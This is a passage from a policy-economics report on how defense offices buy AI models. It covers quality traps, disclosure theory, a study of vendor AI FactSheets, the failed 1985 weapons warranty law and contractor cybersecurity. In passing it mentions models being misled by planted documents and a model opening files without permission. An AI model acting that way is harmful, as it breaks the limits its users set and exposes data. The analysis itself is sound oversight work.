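Zhang and colleagues call this situation a "quality trap", in which both companies sell the standard model even though society would be better off if one of them sold the reliable one. Outside the trap, both companies can settle on reliable models if the development cost is low enough. At intermediate costs, the market may split into a reliable product and a cheap one.

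In the model, both liability and certificates that more users understand make the trap less likely. Liability makes the standard model more expensive to supply, and it works even if no user understands the certificate. But a small amount of liability has little effect. If it adds 1 per user to the cost of the standard model in the example above, the reliable company can recover a development cost of between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on how strongly users prefer one product for its convenience, which is still far below 3.5. The government could also ban the standard model, but then both companies would have to pay the development cost. Zhang and colleagues favor such minimum standards where errors are costly for almost every user.

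The preprint has no data, and its results depend on assumptions that favor the remedies. It assumes that certificates are never false, that liability always reaches the company responsible, and that users who cannot read a certificate draw no conclusion from its absence. In older theory, buyers treat a seller's silence as a sign of bad quality, which pushes all but the worst sellers to disclose. A defense office could treat its bidders' silence the same way, but it would need disclosures that it can verify, and vendors' own written accounts of their products may not be verifiable.

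### Paying for what the buyer can see

A vendor can work hard for its customer and still neglect safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

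In the simplest version, the agent has two tasks and receives a fixed fee plus a bonus for the one the principal can measure. Only time on the measured task earns a bonus, so the agent spends all its time on it. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner cannot easily measure how careful the builder is, and a bonus for speed would discourage care. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

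Procurement offices measure an AI vendor's speed, price and capability, but not its search for rare failures. If a contract depends on benchmark scores, a vendor improves its chances by moving engineers from safety testing to benchmark work, and the office never sees what testing was lost. Offices can also measure refusals. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A vendor can reduce refusals by teaching a model to tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones, or by weakening its safeguards. Weakening safeguards is probably cheaper, and an office that only counts refusals could not tell which method the vendor used.

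A flat fee would remove the vendor's incentive to favor visible work, but it would not give the vendor a reason to do the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that agents will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the principal wishes. In the 2011 experiment, equal mark-ups relied on the same kind of goodwill, which was often missing.

The conflict is smaller when work on one task also improves the other. Training a model to follow instructions more exactly may make it both more useful and safer, so paying for usefulness would also buy some safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one agent and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A defense office could pay the vendor for capability and hire a separate team, without performance bonuses, to look for failures.

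### Does the lemons argument apply to defense?

Buyers in Akerlof's model face many anonymous sellers, while the Defense Department deals with a few well-known companies. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to work on AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Having so few sellers weakens the lemons result somewhat, because an office can investigate four companies much more thoroughly than forty.

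More vendors would not necessarily help. When cheap suppliers also offer lower quality, extra bidders can leave the buyer worse off in a standard auction, according to *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022). If each bidder is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones always bid less, the lowest bid comes from an unsafe vendor 75% of the time with two bidders and 94% of the time with four.

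A large buyer can also write the rules of the competition. Lopomo and colleagues propose that the buyer ban bids below a floor price and draw lots among suppliers who bid exactly that price. In their example, two suppliers have costs between 0 and 1, and the higher-cost supplier is the better one. The buyer gains 0.33 on average from an ordinary auction and about 0.37 with a floor of 0.75. When the lemons problem is severe enough, the buyer does best to ignore price and choose a supplier at random. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Kun Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to auctions that rule out bids in several price ranges. These rules make a careful vendor less likely to lose on price, although the buyer still cannot tell which vendor is careful.

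A program office might not want such a rule, though. If 70% of models are safe and the office pays 80 to a vendor chosen at random, it gains 2 on average. If it instead lets unsafe vendors undercut each other down to their cost of 30, it gets a model worth 40 and gains 10. But the buyer and seller together gain 17 on average with the random choice and only 10 with the cheap model. Lopomo and colleagues find more generally that the buyer prefers a lower floor than would be best for both sides together.

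The department's size could also help it learn. Its AI portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If each user had just one conversation, vendor B's model would produce about 17 serious failures and vendor A's would probably produce none. A central office that collected reports could then tell the two models apart, provided that users noticed the failures.

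Repeat dealing lets the department punish poor quality, much as shoppers punish a brand by not buying it again. Lopomo and colleagues cite research by Calzolari and Spagnolo in which a buyer does better with fewer bidders because the threat of exclusion keeps quality up. The department can carry out such a threat. In September 2026 it was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But exclusion encourages safety work only if the department can tell which vendors are skimping on it. Repeat dealing alone therefore does little to solve the lemons problem, just as reputation alone did little to reduce undertreatment in the 2011 experiment.

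The biggest difference is how prices are set. Akerlof's good sellers leave because the price falls to what an average product is worth. Defense prices depend on negotiations, budgets and commercial price lists, so they need not fall when officials start to doubt quality. An AI company has also usually already built its model for other customers. Suppose the safe vendor has spent 70 of its total costs of 80 on development, so serving the defense office costs only 10 more. It will then accept any price above 10, so an offer of 40 keeps it in the market.

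Careful AI vendors are therefore less likely to leave the defense market than Akerlof's model suggests. But an office that pays 40 whether or not a model is safe gives these vendors no reason to spend another 50 on safety when they plan their next model. They may keep selling to the department but do less safety work.

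## What vendors tell public agencies about their own products: a 2026 study of AI fact sheets

Vendors leave out much of what a buyer needs to know. Of 39 standard forms that AI vendors filled in for US state and local governments, 21 contained no performance results. In theory, competition should lead vendors to disclose more. A vendor that does more safety work than its rivals can try to get paid for it by telling the office what it did. The rivals would then have to reveal their own safety work, because the office would assume the worst about any vendor that kept quiet.

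### Why silence should look bad

Suppose five vendors sell models worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to a defense office, and each can prove its model's value at no cost. If all five stay silent, the office will pay the average, 60. The vendor with the best model can get 100 by disclosing, so it does. The other four models are worth 50 on average, so the next-best vendor discloses too. This continues until only the vendor with the worst model is silent, and the office can work out that its model is worth 20.

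Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and economists call the process "unraveling". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight conditions that unraveling needs. Most of them do not hold for AI safety.

| Condition | Does it hold for the safety of AI models? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one well-defined dimension | No. A model may refuse to help build weapons but be easy to mislead with planted documents. |
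| Sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers do not | Only in part. Vendors know more than buyers but also miss rare failures. |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. It can reveal trade secrets and create legal risk. |
| Competing sellers do not react to each other's moves | No. A few large companies watch each other closely. |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Often not. Superiors judge a program office largely on cost, schedule and performance. |
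| Buyers are all alike | No. Choosing targets requires more safety work than filling in travel forms. |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful, on the laboratory evidence below. |
| Everyone knows how quality varies across the market | No. Comparable figures on serious failures are scarce. |

Vendors must also be able to prove what they disclose, and they cannot easily prove a Potemkin attribute, such as how thoroughly they looked for failures.

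Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple laboratory game to test how people react when information is withheld. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the withholding, at least without repeated feedback. A defense office seldom gets such feedback on safety.

Silence can also be innocent, because a vendor may have nothing to report. Suppose each of the five values is equally likely, but only half of all vendors have tested their models, and the office cannot tell which half. A vendor that has found its model to be worth 20 or 40 can now hide among those that never ran a test. Untested vendors make up 50% of the market, with models worth 60 on average, and those hiding a bad result make up 20%, with models worth 30. The average model from a silent vendor is therefore worth

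(0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) / 0.7 ≈ 51

A vendor whose AI model is worth 20 gains about 31 by saying nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give this as the reason unraveling does not occur in their model.

The large AI developers do not seem to be moving toward full disclosure either. Their average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

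### When nobody can check the claim

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it takes no money or effort to make and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed party whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will convey only rough information this way.

Suppose a vendor knows what share of an office's work its model can do safely, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The office wants to hand over exactly that share. The vendor earns more from heavier use, so it would like the office to hand over 10 percentage points more than that. If the office believed whatever exact figure the vendor gave, a vendor whose model could safely do 40% of the work would claim 50%.

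The office can believe a vendor only about whether the safe share is above or below 30%. It will then hand over the midpoint of that range, 65% of the work if the answer is "above" and 15% if it is "below." A vendor whose true figure is exactly 30% would like the office to hand over 40%, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Vendors with higher figures prefer to answer "above," and those with lower figures prefer "below." If vendors wanted the office to exceed the safe share by 25 points or more, the office could learn nothing even from this rough answer. A vendor that wants the sale whatever its model is like will always give the most favorable answer.

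*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes provable claims and cheap talk as two ends of a range. A signed statement to the government falls in between, because a false one, such as a defense contractor's inflated cybersecurity score, can lead to legal penalties. A promise of "responsible AI" is closer to cheap talk because it is too vague to prove false.

### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

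The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments founded in 2023, has more than 600 public bodies as members. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms, and vendors have to submit one to join.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers on intended use, governance, training data and testing from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). They took the scoring rules from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The scores don't measure whether the answers were true. The researchers also coded the answers for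 recurring omissions and sales language.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor, for example, wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. In another ten, vendors identified the type of data but rarely explained how they had obtained it or which populations it represented.

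Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 reported no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy. The remaining 18 FactSheets reported some result, but none explained the testing well enough for the top score. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer could not have repeated them.

Many answers read like advertisements. One vendor said its product would "revolutionize government operations". Another answered the question about performance by reporting a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write a report. A buyer would also want to know how many of the reports contained errors. Vendors rarely included tests that would have revealed a product's limits or possible harms.

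This is roughly what the theory predicts when unraveling fails. Vendors disclosed facts that were safe to reveal and that a customer would soon discover anyway, and said little about the rest. When a result was missing, neither the researchers nor an official reading the form could tell whether the vendor had run no test, disliked the outcome or wanted to keep it secret. These vendors had joined a transparency program and wanted government customers, so vendors outside the program may well disclose less.

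### How officials used the answers

Officials disagreed about what the FactSheet was for. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know how a product would solve a problem and did not care how the AI worked, while a program manager in a larger city was always thinking about training data.

Officials who wanted to judge quality rarely found enough information. Agencies often relied instead on certificates such as SOC 2, which cover a company's general practices but not how its model behaves. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether the forms were complete.

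The FactSheets were more useful for starting a conversation. For example, if a vendor says it controls bias through mandatory human review, an official can ask what the reviewers do. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers but did its best, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start conversations and relying on audits, pilots or tests to judge quality.

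### Why vendors understate risk

A vendor that reports a weakness may lose the sale to one that does not. One maker of an office chatbot reported 79.5% precision, defined the term, and gave a target of 90%. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". An official comparing the two numbers might choose the second product, even though the first vendor gave the better answer.

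Vendors also worried about trade secrets. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could get their answers through public-records requests, and one said its methods were its "edge". These fears were strongest at small firms with few legal staff.

Written admissions can also become evidence in court. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it did not take enough care. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a review may help prove negligence if it shows that a company knew of a danger and did not respond properly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide investigation findings for this reason. So liability, which worked best in the 2011 experiment, may also lead vendors to write less down. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it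 was, should weaken this incentive because the case does not depend on what the company knew.

A vendor can avoid having to report a bad result by not running the test. In the earlier example, a vendor gets about 51 for an untested model. If it tests the model and may hide a bad result, it gets 51 when the model is worth 20 or 40 and the full value otherwise, which averages about 69. It will therefore pay up to 17 for a test. If the vendor has to report every result, the office knows that a model with no reported result is untested and pays 60 for it. A tested model also brings in 60 on average, so the vendor gains nothing by testing.

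In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, firms that have to disclose still gain something from testing, but less than firms that can stay silent, so they test less. The duty to disclose can therefore leave society worse off. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish every finding. A duty to report AI incidents could likewise discourage vendors from looking for them. But the basic model treats a product's risk as unchangeable, while an AI vendor can often fix the problems a test reveals, which gives it a strong reason to keep testing.

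The government could require the test as well as the report. Polinsky and Shavell note that this would solve the problem if regulators knew exactly what to require, but that regulators' knowledge is limited. US rules, for instance, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A defense office that wrote a list of tests into a contract would have to know which failures matter for its use.

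The office would also need to know how many tests the vendor ran. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, a vendor that runs ten independent tests has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to show the office. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one test, then privately runs more and chooses which results to reveal. If the buyer is unsure enough about how many extra tests are possible, the sender can end up worse off than if it could commit to running only the first. An honest vendor therefore has a reason to show the office its complete test records.

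### The vendors' side

Vendors could not give some of the missing answers because many of them build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and cannot find out what data went into it. The coalition wrote its questions as if whoever fills in the form knows the whole system. Several participants suggested adding standard options for the most common underlying models.

Most of the vendors also supported stricter evaluation, often because it would help them stand out. One said that sharing more had led to better opportunities with state and local governments. But a company takes a risk if it is frank when its competitors are not. A procurement office could reduce that risk by requiring the same test results from every bidder and rejecting bids that leave them out.

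### What would differ for a military buyer

The study covers small firms selling to local governments. All nine vendor interviewees worked at organizations with 200 people or fewer. Their customers often have little AI expertise. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that five of the seven cities studied could not develop AI themselves. The Defense Department has more specialists and money than local governments, and it can question a developer directly instead of a reseller.

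Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives some reason to expect that a demanding customer would learn more. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, about five times as high as the other nine on matters such as training data and computing power, though four companies are too few to be sure why.

A military buyer can also keep answers confidential, which should ease vendors' fear of competitors. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested giving readers different levels of detail according to their security clearance, and giving companies that report risks some protection from liability. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that developers will be more willing to host outside reviewers if the findings stay unpublished, but then the public cannot press them to fix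 serious problems. Confidentiality also does not protect vendors from losing sales, because the office that reads the bad news is the one deciding whether to buy.

Local vendors gave their best answers about what their products were for, but military secrecy may prevent a defense office from telling a vendor how it plans to use a model. The vendor could then describe its ordinary tests accurately without knowing whether they cover that use.

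## The law that required warranties on US weapons

A seller's claim is easier to believe if the seller has to pay when it proves false. Under a warranty, the seller promises to repair or replace the product, or to pay, if it fails to meet stated terms within a stated period. Between 1985 and 1997, US law required a warranty on nearly every major weapon. Where auditors could compare the figures, the military had paid about 19 times as much for warranties as it got back from them, and few officials thought the warranties had improved the weapons.

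### What the law required

In the 1970s and 1980s, Congress received many reports of new weapons that broke down, fell short of their missions or had manufacturing defects. In 1983 the Senate Appropriations Committee complained about paying to correct "defective and shoddy workmanship". GAO's *DOD Warranties* (1987), an audit by the office that reviews federal spending for Congress, gives the history of the law that followed.

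Congress first required warranties in an appropriations act of December 1983. The military and its contractors called the act unworkable, partly because contractors had to guarantee designs they had not controlled. Within a year Congress replaced it with section 2403 of title 10 of the US Code, which applied to production contracts signed after January 1, 1985. It covered weapon systems that cost more than $100,000 each or more than $10 million in total. The prime contractor had to guarantee that the weapon:

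- conformed to the design and manufacturing requirements in the contract;
- had no defects in materials or workmanship at delivery;
- met its "essential performance requirements", meaning the capabilities or reliability it needed for its mission.

The performance guarantee applied only once a weapon was in mature production, after the first units had been built. A contractor that broke any guarantee had to fix the problem at no extra cost to the government or reimburse the government for fixing it. Officials could negotiate how long the warranty lasted, what it excluded and the limit on the contractor's liability.

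The Secretary of Defense could waive the requirement if a warranty was not worth its cost or if the waiver was necessary for national defense. Nobody below an assistant secretary could approve a waiver, and the department had to notify Congress before granting one for a major weapon.

### How a warranty can help a buyer who cannot see quality

*Warranties in Weapon System Procurement* (Kuenne, Richanbach and colleagues, 1987), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, distinguishes three functions of a warranty: insurance, assurance and incentive.

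Insurance covers some of the buyer's loss when a product fails, so hidden poor quality does less damage. Assurance gives the buyer more time to find defects. Without a warranty, a contractor's duty to fix a weapon mostly ends when the government accepts it. A warranty lets the government hold the contractor to its promise after seeing the weapon in use, often without having to prove when the defect arose. The incentive function gives the contractor a reason to take care when nobody is watching, because preventing failures saves it money. Liability gave sellers the same incentive in the 2011 laboratory experiment.

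A warranty can also tell a buyer something before the purchase. It costs less to offer on a good product, because the seller expects fewer claims, so the offer itself can signal quality. Take the earlier example in which a safe AI model is worth 100 to a defense office and costs 80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. Suppose the office pays 100 for a model with a warranty and 40 for one without, and the warranty pays out an amount *W* after a serious failure. Suppose also that 5% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones would lead to a payout. The unsafe vendor earns 10 if it offers no warranty. If it offers one, it earns on average

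100 − 30 − 0.6*W*

This is less than 10 when *W* is above 100. The safe vendor still profits if *W* is below 400. With a payout of 200, only the safe vendor would offer the warranty, and the office could tell the two apart without testing either model.

How well a warranty signals safety depends on how often the office notices failures. If it notices only one in ten, the payout must exceed 1,000, ten times the price of the model, to keep the unsafe vendor from offering the same warranty. A low limit on the vendor's liability would rule out a payout that large. The 1985 law also weakened the signal by requiring every contractor to offer a warranty, so only differences in price and terms could indicate quality.

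### The earlier warranties on electronics

The military already had some encouraging experience with warranties. In the mid-1970s it began buying "reliability improvement warranties", mostly for aircraft electronics. The contractor agreed to repair all failed units for several years at a fixed price, and some contracts also set a target for the average number of operating hours between failures.

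The warranty on TACAN, an aircraft navigation set, cost $12.5 million for four years. The contractor guaranteed 500 hours between failures in the first year and 800 in the last two. If the sets fell short, the contractor had to fix them and supply spares in the meantime. The sets ran for more than 1,000 hours between failures. A contract for another navigation system raised the contractor's repair fee by up to 50% if the equipment ran much longer than the target, and cut the fee by up to 50% if the equipment failed much sooner.

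Kuenne and colleagues list 13 contracts with such warranties. The equipment met or beat its target in 12 of them, and in eight it beat the target by 20% or more. Officials generally considered the program a success, but there was too little data to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

The warranties may also have received credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. Under one Navy warranty, the time between failures of a gyroscope rose from 400 to 520 hours in three years. Over the same period, gyroscopes of the same type without a warranty improved to 442 hours. The warranty could therefore account for 78 of the 120 hours gained, but two analysts whom Kuenne and colleagues cite thought the contractor would have continued its design work without the warranty.

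These warranties suited electronics well because failures were fairly predictable and easy to recognize, and broken units went back to the contractor for repair. The 1985 law extended warranties to tanks, ships and missiles, for which these conditions often did not hold. The law also did little to spread the type of warranty that seemed to have worked. Kuenne and colleagues examined 13 major weapon contracts and found only one reliability improvement warranty, which the Army had dropped by its next contract for the same engine. In many of the contracts, the cap on the contractor's liability was so low compared with its profit that penalties were little threat.

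### What the auditors found

For its 1987 report, GAO reviewed 97 contracts with warranties that six military buying offices had signed in 1984 and 1985. All but one of the warranties complied with the law. But the offices had properly analyzed whether the warranty was worth its price in only nine cases.

Many of the promises were also hard to check. In 82 of the 97 warranties, the contractor guaranteed performance by general reference to specifications and other documents, and 61 of those did not specify how or when to test it. The M1A1 tank, for instance, had to accelerate from 0 to 20 miles per hour in 7.2 seconds on dry, level ground. Testing every such requirement in service would have been expensive, so officials relied on noticing breakdowns and obvious losses of performance. The Maverick missile had a better warranty, which included pass marks for each promise. For example, 95% of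 guidance sections had to pass a set test of their reliability in storage.

GAO's *DOD Warranties* (1989) examined how three buying offices managed their warranties. The Army's tank command had paid $23.6 million for six warranties that had since expired and had recovered $38,987, though it was still processing some claims. One of the six covered M1 tanks and cost $2.9 million. The contractor owed nothing under it until the tanks had failed 5,745 times, and the Army recorded 31 claims.

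GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) covered 38 contracts awarded between 1984 and 1994. GAO estimated that the military was spending about $271 million a year on warranties, not counting its own administrative costs. Regulations required officials to assess each warranty after buying it, but they had done so for only three of the 38.

GAO could find both the price of the warranty and the value of the claims for only eight contracts, which covered four weapon systems.

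| Weapon system | Contracts | Price of warranties | Value of claims | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15E fighter | 2 | $12.0 million | $0.4 million | 3 cents |
| F-16 fighter | 2 | $43.0 million | $3.9 million | 9 cents |
| C-17 transport aircraft | 3 | $37.5 million | $0.7 million | 2 cents |
| Multiple Launch Rocket System | 1 | $1.6 million | $0.1 million | 8 cents |
| Total | 8 | $94.1 million | $5.1 million | 5 cents |

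The government got back about $1 for every $19 it paid, and the contractors kept the difference of $89 million. The final return may have been somewhat better, because some claims could still come in. GAO counted $2.8 million in claims on one F-16 contract, but the program office had projected that they could reach $9.9 million, which would raise the overall return to about $1 for every $8. An Army review of 36 expired missile warranties found a return of 45 cents on the dollar. Even so, the military lost money in every case for which GAO had data.

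### The F-15E warranty

The Air Force paid $12 million for warranties on 72 F-15E fighters bought under 1989 and 1990 contracts. The program office identified 260 possible claims. The contractor accepted 134 and rejected 126, some because the failed part was no longer available to inspect. At an average of $3,000 per repair, the Air Force received $402,000.

If the contractor had accepted all 260 claims, the Air Force would have received $780,000, less than 7% of what it had paid. Some failures probably never became claims. Air Force inspectors estimated in 1992 that maintenance crews reported only 15% to 20% of failures on the forms that many warranties relied on. If the 260 claims were only 15% of those the Air Force could have made, it could have recovered at most about $5.2 million, less than half the price. The warranty would therefore have been too expensive even if the Air Force had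 run it perfectly.

### Why the warranties failed

Warranty prices were high partly because the military was usually the only buyer. A company with thousands of customers can spread the cost of a warranty among them, but the military had to cover a weapon contractor's entire estimate of future repairs. The contractor also wanted extra money for taking on the risk. Kuenne and colleagues argue that paying for this made little sense for the Defense Department, which has far more money and more projects than any contractor and can bear the risk more cheaply. Contractors also seldom faced a rival bid that might have forced them to charge less.

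Some of the cost was hard to see. The Army decided that a $21 million warranty on the Patriot missile was not worth buying, but officials refused to waive the requirement. The Army then renegotiated the price down to $7 million and raised the contractor's target profit to compensate for the added risk. In the 1996 audit, 24 of the 38 warranties had no separate price.

The insurance was also weakest against very large losses, when the government might have needed it most. If a claim had threatened to bankrupt a major contractor, the government would probably have excused the contractor from paying. Between 1959 and 1993, the Defense Department gave contractors more than $4.3 billion (in 1996 dollars) to help them recover from losses.

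Unfiled claims reduced the return further. Maintenance crews had to get damaged aircraft and vehicles back into service quickly, and a warranty claim required them to set the broken part aside and fill in a complicated form. Crews also moved working parts from one vehicle to another, which could void the warranty. An Army study of 21 contracts at the tank command counted 537 claims out of a possible 8,567, or about 6%.

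GAO concluded that the warranties gave contractors little incentive to improve quality, because contractors had already included the expected failures in the price. This explains what the warranties cost better than it explains why quality did not improve, since a contractor with a fixed price still saves money on every repair it avoids. The incentive was weak because each failure cost the contractor so little. For example, if crews reported 20% of failures and the contractor accepted half of those claims, a failure that took $3,000 to repair would cost the contractor $300 on average, and it would lose money by spending more than that to prevent the failure.

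Waivers were so hard to get that program offices kept buying warranties they thought useless. From 1985 to the 1996 audit, only 21 requests reached the assistant secretaries, who approved 15. The F-16 office asked for a waiver in 1991, when the contractor had already built about 1,500 of the aircraft and their performance was well known. The refusal took 11 months. After a second refusal, the office obtained what GAO called "a warranty in name only", which guaranteed 90% mission reliability for aircraft that had already achieved 97.2%.

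### The case for the warranties

A warranty can be useful even when claims are low. If it makes the contractor more careful, fewer weapons will fail and the buyer will have less to claim. GAO compared prices with claims, so it would have counted that success as a loss. Some officials also reported unquantified benefits, such as faster repairs and a set procedure for resolving disputes.

Most of the program officials GAO asked had seen no improvement in quality from the warranties, or only a slight one that they could not measure. The manager of the F-15 warranty reported that the contractor had not designed or built any parts differently because of it. A 1992 Army study concluded that the warranties were extremely unlikely to have led to improvements that would not have happened otherwise, but noted that no model existed for measuring such an effect. As for faster repairs, other officials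 told GAO that contractors routinely disputed claims.

This evidence is largely the opinions of officials, many of whom disliked the paperwork. But to break even, the F-15E warranties would have had to prevent nearly 3,900 more repairs at $3,000 each, or about 54 per aircraft. Preventing a single crash might also have justified the cost, but the warranties could hardly have prevented one if the contractor changed nothing.

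Later experience with ships suggests that contract terms matter. GAO's *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (2016) reviewed six ships and found that guarantees had not improved cost or quality for five of them. On four, the government paid 89% of the cost of correcting defects, including a profit for the builder. Navy officials said they accepted these costs in return for a lower purchase price, according to WorkBoat's *Navy pays extra to fix new ship defects, auditors report*. Defense News' *GAO* (2016) reported that GAO praised the Coast Guard's use of warranties on its Fast Response Cutter. The Coast Guard had combined them with a fixed-price contract, as commercial ship buyers do. Many of the ships' defects were in basic work such as welding, which is much easier to judge than the safety of an AI model.

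### Repeal

The Defense Department proposed repealing the law in 1992, and an advisory panel on acquisition law did the same in January 1993, but Congress made only small changes in 1994. GAO recommended repeal in June 1996, with the department's strong support. According to GAO, Congress repealed section 2403 in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998; the U.S. Code dates the repeal to November 18, 1997. Program managers could still buy a warranty where they thought it worthwhile, but no longer needed permission to go without one.

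### What a warranty on AI safety would need

Some of GAO's objections apply less to AI. GAO saw little need for warranties as assurance or signals of quality, because the military often helped design its weapons, approved the production processes and tested the results. A defense office that buys a finished AI model has usually done none of this. The vendor also has many other customers who can share the cost of a warranty. However, a flaw in a widely used model could affect all those customers at once, so a vendor might still charge a lot to cover that risk, or refuse to.

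Buyers of commercial products have some protection even without a written warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law for US sales of goods, a seller implicitly promises that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment, the product must be fit for that purpose too. The standard federal contract clause for commercial products has long included similar promises. But sellers can disclaim implied warranties. Software companies commonly do this by supplying products "as is", and AI companies' standard terms have generally done the same.

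Kuenne and colleagues note that a specific warranty in a defense contract replaces the implied ones, so a narrow written promise about AI safety could leave the office with less protection than no written promise at all. Commercial warranties usually limit the buyer's recovery to the price of the product, which may be tiny compared with the harm from a military failure.

A useful AI warranty would need a measurable promise. "The model is safe" is too vague, but the vendor could promise no more than one serious failure per million conversations, if the contract defined a serious failure. To avoid repeating the mistake made with the F-16, the office would also have to refuse a guarantee based on a test that the model has already passed.

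The office would then have to detect any breach. Suppose it has 10 million conversations a year, so the promise allows ten serious failures. Vendor A's model from the first example, which fails once in 10 million conversations, would produce one failure, and Vendor B's, which fails once in 100,000, would produce about a hundred. If the office recorded only 6% of B's failures, the same share of possible claims that the tank command filed, it would count about six and conclude that B had kept its promise.

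Rare failures also require a long warranty. If the vendor promised no more than one failure in 10 million conversations, the office would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to be reasonably confident that the promise was true, which would take three years. Kuenne and colleagues recommend performance warranties of at least two years for weapons, because under a shorter warranty a contractor may find it cheaper to keep repairing a bad design than to change it. Since an AI vendor may replace its model well before the warranty ends, the warranty would have to cover the whole service, including every update.

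The Pentagon's guidelines from the 1970s listed 15 conditions under which a reliability improvement warranty was likely to work. AI would probably meet some of the most relevant ones but not others.

| Condition | Does a frontier model in military use meet it? |
|---|---|
| Failures are easy to identify | Only some. Users will notice an outage but may miss an invented source. |
| Outside causes do not produce failures | No. A badly worded prompt or a document planted by an enemy can cause one. |
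| The buyer and seller know how and where the product will operate | Often not, because people use the same model for many tasks. |
| The contractor can get data on failures | Yes, if the vendor can see the logs, which may be difficult on a classified network. |
| The product can become more reliable | Yes. A vendor can retrain a model and update many users at once. |
| The buyer will use the product heavily | Yes, if the department makes it widely available. |

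A warranty therefore seems most practical for failures that software can log, such as a model opening files without permission. For errors such as misleading summaries, the office would need people to check a sample of the model's work, and the vendor would have reason to dispute their findings unless both sides had agreed in advance who would do the checking.

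## From self-assessment to outside assessors: cybersecurity in defense contracts

A warranty pays out only after the buyer notices a failure, and the buyer may never notice a failure of computer security. The Defense Department at first relied on contractors' promises to protect the military information on their computers. It later told them to grade their own security, and then planned to make many of them hire outside assessors. The department suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become a standard requirement.

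### Why the department cannot see a contractor's security

About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and many of them store sensitive information. Suppose two machine shops bid to make the same missile part, and one has spent far more than the other on protecting the drawings. The finished parts will be identical. A spy who copies the careless shop's drawings leaves the originals in place, so the shop may not notice and the department may never find out. The careless shop may also go for years without an attack. A supplier's security is therefore a credence good, like the safety of an AI model.

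The same two problems follow. The shop pays for the security, but soldiers bear most of the harm if an enemy studies the drawings, so there is moral hazard. The careless shop has lower costs and can underbid the careful one, which leads to adverse selection.

But security is easier to inspect than AI safety. A visitor to the shop can see whether employees need more than a password to log in, or whether they send drawings from their own phones. Much of a contractor's security is therefore a credence attribute, which a qualified outsider can check, rather than a Potemkin attribute.

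### From a promise to a score

A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, sets the basic duty. It is part of the department's supplement to the federal procurement rules and covers companies that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. These companies had until the end of 2017 to implement the 110 security requirements, usually called controls, in SP 800-171, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

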